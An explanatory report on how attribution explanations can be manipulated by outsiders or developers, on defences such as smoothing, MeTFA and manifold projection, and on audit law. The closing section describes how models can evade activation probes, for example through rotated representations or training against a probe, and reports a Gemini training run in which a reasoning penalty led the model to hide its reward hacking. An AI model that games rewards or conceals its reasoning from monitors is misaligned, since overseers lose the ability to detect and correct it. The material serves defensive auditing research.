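An outsider who alters an input exploits sharp bends in the model's output surface, while a developer who alters the model exploits behaviour that tests on real data don't reveal. A defence against one may therefore do nothing against the other, and most published defences deal with outsiders. They aim to make explanations more stable, so that a slight change to the input changes the explanation only slightly. A stable explanation can still be wrong, so researchers have to check its correctness in other ways.

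### Smoothing the explanation

The simplest defence leaves the model unchanged and computes the explanation from a smoother version of it. Dombrowski and colleagues use softplus to do this and call the method β-smoothing. They found that a β of about 1 works well. An older method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their explanation maps.

SmoothGrad and β-smoothing do nearly the same thing. In the earlier example, max(*x*₁, *x*₂) has a gradient of (1, 0) at the point (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). If SmoothGrad adds noise with a typical size of 0.1 to each input, the first input is larger in about 53% of the noisy copies at the first point and 47% at the second. The averaged gradients are therefore about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), which are much closer together. For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that β-smoothing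 gives the map that SmoothGrad would approach with infinitely many copies and a suitable kind of noise. For deeper networks, they only observed that the maps look similar.

β-smoothing and SmoothGrad both recovered the original maps from images designed to fool the unsmoothed ones. Dombrowski and colleagues then tested attacks that assumed knowledge of the smoothing and targeted the smoothed maps directly. In 100 such attacks, the manipulated maps resembled the target less than they did without smoothing, even though the images were changed at least as much. β-smoothing needs one forward and backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50.

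These attacks were designed to reduce the distance between two maps. But as the two-input example showed, smoothing can keep two maps close together without keeping the same feature ranked first.

Chen and colleagues tested this with an attack on the feature ranking. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked features that stayed top-ranked after the attack. They counted the top 8 features for the first three datasets, which are tables of personal data, and the top 50 for the others. Their softplus networks used softplus throughout, not only to compute the explanation.

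| Dataset | Ordinary network | Softplus network | Network trained with R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 87.6 | 97.4 | 92.1 |
| Bank (marketing) | 83.0 | 95.4 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.2 | 99.5 | 92.0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 66.5 | 67.2 | 75.0 |
| ADHD (graphs) | 45.5 | 42.5 | 71.6 |
| BP (graphs) | 69.4 | 68.7 | 71.5 |

Softplus helped a great deal on tabular data but hardly at all on images and graphs. The choice of attack also mattered. On the ADHD data, the ordinary network kept 81.1% of its top features under an attack that maximised the distance between maps, but 45.5% under the ranking attack. A weak attack can therefore make an undefended network look robust. Dombrowski and colleagues' tests also used distance, so they may overstate how well smoothing protects the ranking.

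### Training models to have stable explanations

The last column of the table shows R2ET, Chen and colleagues' own defence, which changes how the developer trains the model. The training minimises

(prediction error) − λ₁ × (gaps between top-ranked and other features) + λ₂ × (curvature).

The second term in R2ET's training objective rewards the model when its leading features score well above the rest, and the third penalises gradients that change quickly. R2ET did better than softplus on images and graphs, but worse than ordinary training on the Bank data. A version without the third term kept 100% of the top features there, so the best choice depends on the data.

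Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, use a less direct method called ATEX. From each training image, they take a short step along the gradient, then a sideways step at right angles to it. They train the model to give the same output before and after the sideways step. If the output doesn't change in any sideways direction, the gradient can only point along the original line. This avoids calculating how the gradient itself changes, which takes a lot of computation.

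Tang and colleagues compared ATEX with a softplus network on small pictures of clothing. Under the strongest attack meant to suppress the important pixels, ATEX preserved 70% of the top pixels and softplus alone preserved 48%. On handwritten digits, the figures were 81% and 68%. Accuracy on the clothing images was 88.4% with the mildest version of ATEX and 87.0% with the strongest, and it hardly varied on the digits. In one test with a small targeted attack, ATEX preserved slightly fewer top pixels than softplus.

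Both defences depend on an honest developer, who uses them to protect customers from outsiders. A dishonest developer could use the same techniques to make a false map stable.

### Guaranteeing the top-ranked features

A certified guarantee would mean that no change to a given input smaller than some distance *r* can push a feature out of the explanation's top *k*. It would hold against every attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented.

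One way to obtain such a guarantee is to compare the gap between two scores with the fastest rate at which each can change. If the gap is *h* and the scores change by at most *L*₁ and *L*₂ per unit of distance, they cannot swap places within a distance of

*r* = *h* / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

In the smoothed example with β = 1, the scores at (1.00, 0.99) differ by 0.005, and *L*₁ + *L*₂ is about 0.71. This gives a guaranteed distance of 0.007, which is also the true distance to the nearest point where the scores swap order. With β = 1000, the scores differ by almost 1, but their maximum rates of change are a thousand times higher. The formula then guarantees only 0.0014, a fifth of the true distance. In a deep network, it is hard to find limits on these rates that are tight enough to be useful.

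Chen and colleagues call their explanations "provable", but neither of their theorems guarantees that an attack will fail or take long. One gives a maximum number of steps after which their attack algorithm either swaps two features or gives up, so an attack could still succeed quickly. The other limits how often random nearby inputs would produce a wrong ranking, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

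### Using the median of several maps

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeTFA, a statistical defence that works with almost any attribution method. It makes noisy copies of the input, ten by default, and computes an attribution map for each. For every pixel, it then drops the extreme scores and averages the rest to estimate the median. It can also mark a pixel as reliably important if all ten scores exceed a threshold, which would happen less than once in 1,000 times if the pixel's median score were below that threshold.

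Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA with RISE, which explains an image by querying the model on partly hidden copies. When they added noise to the images, MeTFA more than halved the variation in RISE's maps. MeTFA's gradient maps varied up to 11% less than SmoothGrad's. MeTFA has to compute ten explanations instead of one, although it can do so in parallel.

They then attacked maps from three methods, CAM, LRP and MASK, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each. Against CAM and MASK, the attacker changed the prediction and tried to keep the map looking harmless, while against LRP, the attacker kept the prediction and changed the map. The table gives the average distance between the attacker's target map and the map the reader would see, so a higher number means a less successful attack.

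| Method | No defence | MeTFA, attacker unaware | MeTFA, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

The adapting attacker, who knew all of MeTFA's settings, undid more than half of its benefit for CAM but made little difference for the other two methods. The results don't show that the defended maps were correct, because a map can be far from both the attacker's target and the original. MeTFA's statistical guarantee doesn't show this either, because it concerns random noise around the image the reader has, which an attacker may already have altered.

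### Removing what real data leave undetermined

Unlike most defences, the one Anders and colleagues propose is aimed at manipulation by the developer. It keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the data manifold, because a developer can freely choose the rest without changing the model's decisions on real data.

In the credit example, the direction that leads away from real applicants is (0, 0.4, −1) for gender, income and tax. Removing that direction from the original weights of (0.9, 0.1, 0) leaves about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03). Removing it from the altered weights of (0.9, 400.1, −1000) gives exactly the same result. The bank's trick has no effect on the projected explanation, and gender is again by far the largest entry.

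The bank's manifold is known because the tax rule defines it. For images, someone has to estimate it. Anders and colleagues used two methods:

1. For handwritten digits and clothing, they found the training images most similar to the one being explained and fitted a flat surface through them.
2. For CIFAR-10, where even the most similar images differ too much, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The ways in which the rebuilt image changes as the code changes show which directions lie along the surface.

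The second method took about 48 hours on four GPUs. Anders and colleagues say the same task for ImageNet would be difficult and require a lot of computation, and they leave it to future work.

The projection largely removed the false "42" from the manipulated networks' maps. When a network was trained specifically to manipulate the projected maps of clothing images, these were considerably harder to change than ordinary ones. In theory, two models that agree on all real data must have identical projected gradients, so the attacker can exploit only errors in the estimated surface and small differences in the models' outputs.

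The auditor needs the model's gradients and a trustworthy collection of data. A developer who supplies the images used to estimate the surface can influence which directions the projection removes. The projection also can't separate the bank's gender column from a title column that always matches it in real data.

### Making queries more realistic

LIME and SHAP need a different defence, because a model can be built to detect their unrealistic queries and apply a harmless rule to them. The obvious defence is to make the queries more realistic. If the queries were indistinguishable from real cases, the model's detector could do no better than guess, so the model would apply the harmless rule to real people as often as to queries. Its discrimination would then largely disappear or become visible. This defence weakens as the queries become less realistic, and a developer can respond by training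 a better detector.

Realistic queries are hard to produce for images. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) give the example of a classifier that tells camels from cows. To check whether the sky matters, one could paint it a single colour, but the classifier might react to the strangeness of the picture rather than the missing sky. A generative model could paint a believable replacement, but that model might have its own biases and be just as hard to interpret as the classifier.

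Bhalla and colleagues instead retrain the classifier to tolerate the painted areas. Their method alternates between finding the smallest part of each image that preserves the output when a filler covers the rest and training the model to give its original output on those partly covered images. They report that the retrained models closely match the originals and that the resulting maps agree with approximately known answers.

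A defence that retrains the model suits a developer who then deploys the retrained version. It gives an auditor less assurance if the original model stays in use, because the explanation then describes a different model, which the developer trained.

### A stable explanation can still be wrong

The bank's altered credit model has the same gradient for every applicant. Changing an application can't alter that gradient, so the formula for a guaranteed distance gives infinity. The explanation is perfectly stable, but it hides the model's reliance on gender.

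Stability is therefore no substitute for faithfulness, and the two can conflict. Gan and colleagues scored maps by revealing or deleting the highest-ranked pixels and recording how the model's prediction changed. MeTFA lowered RISE's score from 0.401 to 0.374 on clean images but raised it from 0.378 to 0.846 on noisy ones. They suggest that the original maps pick up fragile details that the model uses, and that MeTFA averages these details away. If so, MeTFA's maps leave out part of the reason the model made a particular prediction. They also acknowledge that MeTFA can't repair a method with more serious faults.

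Deletion scores are imperfect. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a model that answers yes if either of two features is present. When both are present, deleting one changes nothing, so the deleted feature wrongly scores as useless. Deleting pixels also produces the kind of strange image that Bhalla and colleagues warn about. A claim that a defence preserves faithfulness is weak if it rests only on deletion scores.

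### Does the map depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that a faithful saliency method should pass. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. This destroys what the network learned, so the network's saliency maps should change. The second trains a network on data with shuffled labels. The network can memorise these labels but does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

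The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both produced maps of a bird photograph in which the bird's shape remained visible after many layers had been randomised. But the signed scores lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture's outline shows through even when the other factor is meaningless. Someone looking at such a map could easily believe that it explained the network, even if the network had learned nothing.

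*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the first test depend on the images used. If a photograph contains one obvious object, any map may highlight it. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. This weakens the case for rejecting the method altogether, but its failure on ordinary photographs still matters to anyone using it on them.

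Passing the first test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) overinterpreted a pass when it applied the test to a new image model and took the low similarity between maps as a sign that they show what the model detects. A fairwashed network's false maps also depend on its weights, because the developer created the maps by adjusting those weights. The plain gradient passes both tests, yet outsiders and developers can both manipulate it.

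### Planting a known cause

A stricter check is to build a model that is known to rely on a particular feature and see whether the explanation identifies that feature. Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of similar bird species. They assigned the labels at random, so nothing about the birds could predict the label. They altered every image in one of the two classes, for example by blurring part of it or adding a watermark. Any model that scored well above 50% on new images had to be using the alteration.

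Removing other clues that the model could use is essential. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier dataset in which the background was supposed to cause a model's predictions about dogs and birds. They found that a model could also do well using the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the animals might have been correct.

Of 100 trained networks, 70% reached an accuracy above 95%. The maps for these networks should have placed almost all of their scores in the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of the total score in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. Maps were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although the absence was just as informative to the model.

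Attention weights did worse. Zhou and colleagues randomly labelled beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The model classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%.

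Zhou and colleagues recommend such a trial run before using an explanation method on a real model. If a method can't find an obvious cause in these networks, which weren't trained to conceal it, it is unlikely to find a hidden one. Success is less informative, because the method could still fail on a network that was trained to conceal the cause. An auditor worried about fairwashing could repeat the trial with networks fine-tuned to hide the cause.

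### When several methods agree

An explanation can be wrong even when several methods give it, as the altered credit model shows. For the rejected woman, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input and SHAP's usual shortcut all put gender's share below 1%. All three results depend on how the model treats applicants who can't exist.

Suppose that each of three methods misses a hidden cause 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases, but if they fail on the same cases, all three miss it in 20%, and the second and third methods add nothing. Anders and colleagues produced such a shared failure with a single manipulated network that fooled three gradient methods.

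Some methods agree because they are mathematically the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, in certain ReLU networks, a version of LRP and a version of DeepLIFT both give exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Running all three on such a network would give an auditor no more evidence than running one.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they use different information. In the credit example, changing only the applicant's gender exposes the discrimination. For feature visualisations, a similar check is to look at a wide sample of real photographs that activate the unit.

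### Who each defence restrains

| Defence or check | Whom it restrains | What happens if they adapt |
|---|---|---|
| β-smoothing and SmoothGrad | An outsider who edits inputs | Maps are still harder to steer, but their rankings may not be safe |
| R2ET and ATEX | An outsider who edits inputs | Attacks on the defended networks still move some top features |
| Certified guarantee | An outsider who edits inputs | It holds for any attack within the stated distance |
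| MeTFA | An outsider who edits inputs | Much of the benefit disappears for CAM, little for LRP and MASK |
| Projection onto the data manifold | A developer, if the auditor has gradients and independent data | It held up well on small images |
| Realistic queries | A developer whose model recognises queries | The developer can train a better detector |
| Randomisation tests and planted causes | Nobody directly, since they test the method | A manipulated model can still mislead a method that passes |

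The researchers who proposed smoothing, MeTFA and the projection also designed the adaptive attacks on them. The ADHD results show that a defence can look strong until someone tries a better attack, so these adaptive attacks are only a first test.

A developer who controls both the model and the explanation method can also choose the smoothing level, the comparison data or the method itself after seeing which gives the most favourable map. Heo and colleagues could visibly distort SmoothGrad's maps only by making the model much less accurate, so smoothing may make fairwashing harder, but only if the developer can't switch to another method. A cryptographic proof could show that the developer ran an agreed method on an agreed model, but it would not make the method reliable.

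## Can an auditor or regulator rely on explanations supplied by the developer?

A developer who can pick the most favourable of several explanations doesn't have to forge one to mislead an auditor. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP therefore can't serve the purposes for which the law calls for explanations. They focus on single decisions about people, such as a refused loan, and argue as follows:

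1. The bank and the applicant have opposing interests. A bank that has refused a loan doesn't want to give the applicant grounds for a complaint.
2. An explanation helps the applicant to contest the decision, or to do better next time, only if it is true.
3. A complicated model has no single true ranking of reasons, so many plausible explanations fit the same decision.
4. The bank chooses among them, because it picks the method, the settings, the comparison data and the model itself.
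5. An examiner can check the explanation only by querying the model, and anyone who can query the model can test it for discrimination directly.

They conclude that such explanations are redundant at best. At worst, they make an arbitrary decision look justified.

### How well the argument holds up

A lender and a refused applicant clearly have conflicting interests, but this isn't true of everyone who gives and receives explanations. Bordt and colleagues make exceptions for debugging, scientific research and, to a degree, medical diagnosis. In many commercial cases, the interests conflict only in part. A bank doesn't want to lose good customers because of a faulty model, and the developer of a powerful language model has reasons to find out whether it is dangerous as well as reasons to release it on time. Bordt and colleagues also note that people who deal with each other repeatedly have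 an incentive to explain themselves correctly, because they would lose trust if they gave a false explanation, but this works only if somebody can discover that the explanation was false.

To show that many explanations fit the same decision, the researchers trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained one person's prediction with four methods. SHAP gave a high score to age, while DiCE, which looks for changes to the input that would reverse the decision, ranked capital gains highest. In German credit records, they found more than 100 different combinations of changes for each person that would have reversed the decision, so a bank could choose which to mention.

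Some explanations are still better than others. There is a definite answer to whether a model would have approved an applicant if her form had said "male", and an explanation that implies the wrong answer is false. Zhou and colleagues planted the cause of a model's predictions themselves, so they could show that attribution maps were wrong. The ambiguity is mainly in how to divide the credit among features that acted together.

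The bank's freedom to choose is harder to dismiss. The choice of comparison data alone can remove gender from the explanation of the original credit model, before anyone has tampered with its weights. SHAP's shortcut compares the applicant with the average of a reference group. When that group was all applicants, the rejected woman scored −0.9 for gender and 0.02 for income. Suppose the bank instead compares her with women it has recently approved, whose average income is 0.6. The scores are then

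gender: 0.9 × (−1 − (−1)) = 0, and income: 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.01.

The explanation now attributes her low score to her income alone. This correctly explains why she scored lower than those women, but not why she scored so much lower than a man would have. Bordt and colleagues show the same effect on an artificial dataset with two groups.

A regulator could remove much of this freedom by fixing the method, settings and reference group in advance, but the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two models of similar accuracy on a set of diabetes records. The models agreed on 94% of test cases, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even where they agreed. Both explanations may have been correct, but a bank with two equally accurate models could pick the one with the more convenient explanation, and an examiner would struggle to object.

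Bordt and colleagues are also right that an examiner with query access doesn't need the bank's explanations to look for discrimination, because she can submit her own test cases and compare the approval rates. An explanation could still save her time by narrowing her search, since a model with 300 columns has 44,850 pairs of columns that might matter in combination. But a bank that is hiding discrimination is unlikely to give her a useful explanation.

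### Catching careless developers

The argument assumes that whoever supplies the explanation is thinking strategically. Many developers are merely careless, and even a flawed explanation can reveal their mistakes. An explanation showed that the classifier examined by Ribeiro and colleagues relied on the word "Posting", which nobody was trying to hide. Likewise, a lender that hasn't noticed its model uses gender may reveal this by running SHAP on its default settings and forwarding the results.

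Suppose that 20 out of 100 lenders use gender, and that 10 of these 20 carelessly send explanations that reveal it. A regulator who reads the explanations catches those 10. Of the 90 lenders with clean explanations, 10 still use gender, so a clean explanation lowers the probability that a lender uses gender from 20% to 11%. If only 2 of the 20 are careless, it lowers the probability to 18%. An incriminating explanation is worth following up, but a clean one is weak evidence that a lender doesn't use gender, and it becomes weaker as lenders learn what regulators look for. The harm Bordt and colleagues fear occurs when a regulator accepts a clean explanation and skips the other tests.

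### What the law requires

Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and lets people contest them and ask for a human to intervene. Only Recital 71, which isn't binding, mentions a right to "an explanation" of a particular decision. Bordt and colleagues therefore concluded in 2022 that the GDPR contains no general right to an explanation.

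The Court of Justice of the European Union strengthened these rights in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring that explanations be faithful, but the Court set no technical test for faithfulness. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

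Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a more explicit right, which covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* summarises it as letting people significantly affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. That wording does not require the explanations to be faithful to how the system works. The duty to explain also falls on the organisation that uses the system, which depends on the developer's instructions for much of what it knows, so a bank that bought its model may pass on an explanation it cannot check.

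An amendment postponed most rules for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date may not have moved. That may make little practical difference, because the postponed sections include the rules that define high-risk systems and the developer's duty to provide instructions.

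American credit law is more specific about accuracy. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can request them. The official commentary requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But it lets lenders that use a scoring system choose how to select the reasons. For example, they may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed.

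These two comparisons can give different answers that are both accurate. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 12 for length of employment. The averages are 30 and 25 for all applicants, and 18 and 24 for those who only just passed. She falls furthest short on income when compared with all applicants (by 20 points against 13), but on employment when compared with those who only just passed (by 12 points against 8). A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so a lender that uses one must first choose an attribution method, which gives it still more freedom over the explanation.

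### Queries, weights and training records

Auditors can avoid depending on the developer's explanations if they have access to the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need access to the model's internals and information about how the developer built it.

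| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's explanations | What the developer claims, and sometimes a fault the developer overlooked | The developer may have picked a convenient method, setting or model |
| Queries to the model | How the model treats cases of the auditor's choice, such as two applicants who differ only in gender | Rare behaviour may not appear, and the model may respond differently to tests |
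| The weights | Whether the developer's explanations are reproducible, what other methods show, and how the model responds to stronger attacks or further training | The auditor's own tools may mislead, and customers may be using another model |
| Training records and code | Which data, penalties and selection rules produced the model | The records may be incomplete or too extensive to check |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes query results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the system that customers use, and if the system can't distinguish an audit from ordinary use. Slack and colleagues built models that can distinguish the queries LIME and SHAP send from ordinary inputs. An auditor who submits realistic cases is harder to detect, but may still miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one input in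 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

An auditor who has the weights can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that cause misbehaviour. But only the training records can show whether the developer picked this model for its clean explanations. Bordt and colleagues agree that full disclosure would allow powerful tests, but they doubt that an examiner would have the staff and computing resources to re-examine or retrain a system built by a large team.

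### Proving that the developer ran the declared method

Many people who receive explanations will never have access to the weights. Cryptography can give them some assurance while keeping the model secret. *ExpProof* (2025) does this for LIME in four steps:

1. The developer publishes the model's architecture and LIME's settings, including how it generates altered copies of an input.
2. The developer also publishes commitments to the weights and to a source of randomness. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides its contents but prevents the developer from changing them later.
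3. For each customer, the developer computes the decision, runs the model on the altered copies and fits LIME's linear formula to the outputs.
4. The customer receives the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the customer check that both came from the committed weights and declared settings, without revealing the weights.

The proof doesn't have to reproduce every step of the fitting, because the developer also supplies a second set of numbers, called a dual solution, which sets a lower limit on the error of any possible formula. If the reported formula has an error of 4.02 and the lower limit is 4.00, its error is within 0.02 of the lowest possible. The published settings include the largest gap allowed.

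The commitments prevent a bank from making decisions with one model and explaining another, because the proof ties the decision and the explanation to the same weights. They also prevent it from rerunning LIME until the random copies produce a convenient explanation. If 10% of runs left gender out of the top three features, a bank free to rerun LIME 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one such explanation.

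None of this makes LIME faithful. The bank could commit to the altered credit weights, run LIME exactly as declared and attach a valid proof to an explanation in which gender appears to have a negligible effect. It could also try many models and settings before committing. The proof must also cover the model's output on every altered copy of the input, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

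A cryptographic commitment could be more useful when combined with an inspection. If an auditor examined the weights and confirmed that they matched the published commitment, customers could verify that their decisions came from the model the auditor had seen. The audit would provide the assurance, and the cryptography would extend it to people without access to the weights.

### Audits of frontier developers

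Governments are starting to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. Illinois passed the first such American law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

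The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published safety documents. The access clause does not mention weights, activations or training records. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers adapt their existing procedures for outside access to model weights, so the firm evidently considers such access possible.

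What is "reasonably necessary" depends on the auditor's task, which is mainly to establish whether the developer has complied with the law and its own published safety framework. If the framework commits the developer to checking each model with probes, an auditor could argue that confirming this requires the activations. If the framework doesn't mention interpretability, the auditor has little basis for requesting them. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer misled by its own interpretability tools might well be exempt.

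Regulators may see less than the auditor does. The developer can redact the audit report to protect trade secrets or security before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to read the full version. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, so unless the developer redacts that part, readers can tell whether the auditor examined the model or only documents about it.

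The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, requires an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls are working, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. To assess a control based on probes properly, the auditor would need access to the model's activations and examples of the behaviour that the probes should detect. Mascellino's account of the two-page accord mentions no right to either, and the accord is voluntary.

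The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The minimum standards for the controls aren't due until a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should measure. Their access will depend largely on the contracts they negotiate, including access to any records of whether the developer used interpretability readings to train the model or to decide which version to release.

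## What would put a capable model under pressure to defeat interpretability tools?

Records of how a developer trained and selected a model matter because a falsely reassuring reading usually arises only when something in that process favors it. In the earlier experiments, where models behaved alike but gave different readings, a person had chosen the misleading model, for example by writing a training objective that changed what the tool highlighted. Ordinary training has no such objective, so if a hundred possible models fit a task equally well and only one gives a falsely clean reading, nothing in particular steers training toward that one.

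The tricks also don't transfer directly to probes. The altered credit model relied on applicants who could not exist, whereas a probe usually reads activations that real inputs produce. But a probe can fail if the network encodes the same information differently. Suppose a pair of activations is (2, 0) for a harmful request and (0, 0) for a harmless one, and a probe flags a request when the first number exceeds 1. Rotating every such pair by 70 degrees turns (2, 0) into (0.68, 1.88) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged. If the surrounding layers adjust to match, the model's outputs stay the same, but the probe misses the harmful request. A new probe that read the second number would catch it.

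How likely a misleading reading is when nobody sets out to produce one depends on what happens to the model during development and use. There are five main routes:

| Route | What it needs | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model on a tool's reading | A decision to put the reading into the training objective | Yes, in experiments |
| The developer adjusts or chooses models until the reading is clean | Repeated tests with the same tool | No known case with an interpretability tool |
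| A penalty reaches a readable channel by accident | A mistake in the training set-up | Yes for written reasoning, but no known case for activations |
| Ordinary training shifts the activations | A tool that stays fixed while the model changes | Yes, repeatedly |
| The model acts on what it knows about the tool | Knowledge of the tool, a reason to defeat it and a means of doing so | Yes for written records, but no known case for activations |

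### Training on the reading

Suppose a model can earn 10 points on a task by taking a forbidden shortcut and 6 by doing the work properly. The developer subtracts 8 points whenever a probe detects a shortcut. A detected shortcut now earns 2 points, less than honest work, but an undetected one still earns 10. Training may never find an undetected shortcut, because it improves the model in small steps and might settle on honest work first. But if the probe misses an occasional shortcut, training will reinforce whatever made that shortcut hard to detect, even if the model doesn't know that the probe exists.

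*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that produced language models whose outputs were still harmful but no longer flagged by a fixed activation monitor. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, however, describes early results in which detectors that read a model's internals showed promising robustness under adversarial pressure. The strength of the pressure may also matter. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward produced more capable and better aligned agents when the optimisation was light. Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever deliberately train on internal readings.

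Even training meant to make a model easier to explain can damage the information that interpretability tools rely on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested an objective that moved a model's activations closer to a reconstruction of them. The reconstruction omitted some detail from the original activations, and the model came to match it by losing that detail. Newly trained probes also did worse, so the information had been lost rather than moved. The model still predicted text as well as before, so a developer who checked only its performance would have missed the damage.

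### Retrying until the reading is clean

A developer can keep a tool out of training and still put pressure on it by training new models until one passes. Suppose a training recipe produces a deceptive model 95% of the time, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive models but never an honest one. Out of 1,000 models, 95 deceptive ones and 50 honest ones would pass. A developer who tested a single model would probably find the problem. One who retrained after every failure would need about seven attempts on average, and the model that passed would have a 66% chance of being deceptive. If the recipe produced deceptive models only half the time, that chance would be 9%. Anyone judging a passing result therefore needs to know how many earlier models failed.

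Choosing between finished models based on a tool's reading usually creates much less pressure than training on that reading. Choosing one of 16 models conveys at most four bits of information, while training may adjust billions of weights over thousands of steps. But the pressure accumulates if the developer changes the data or the reward after each bad reading and keeps the changes that improve the reading.

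### An accidental penalty at Google

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe how Google accidentally put pressure on the model's written reasoning, the readable text in which it works through a problem before answering. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended, also acted on this text.

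To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during the run. Over the same period, characteristics of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who watched only the reasoning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

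If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. On this estimate, the telltale words disappeared much faster than the admissions, so a monitor that searched for those words would have lost most of its signal, but one that tracked meaning could still have caught most of the hacks.

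Google also examined a comparable run after hiding the model's thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. But this was only one small run and one comparison, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

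The penalty lowered the reward for using certain words, but the hacks themselves could still earn a reward, so training led the model to use those words less. This can happen without the model planning to deceive.

### How far text is a guide to activations

Written reasoning is an imperfect analogue of activations because a model can leave a step out of the text and still perform it. Activations are the computation itself, so they must contain any information the model is using in some form. Pressure on the text can remove the evidence from it, whereas pressure on a probe may only move the evidence to where the probe doesn't detect it.

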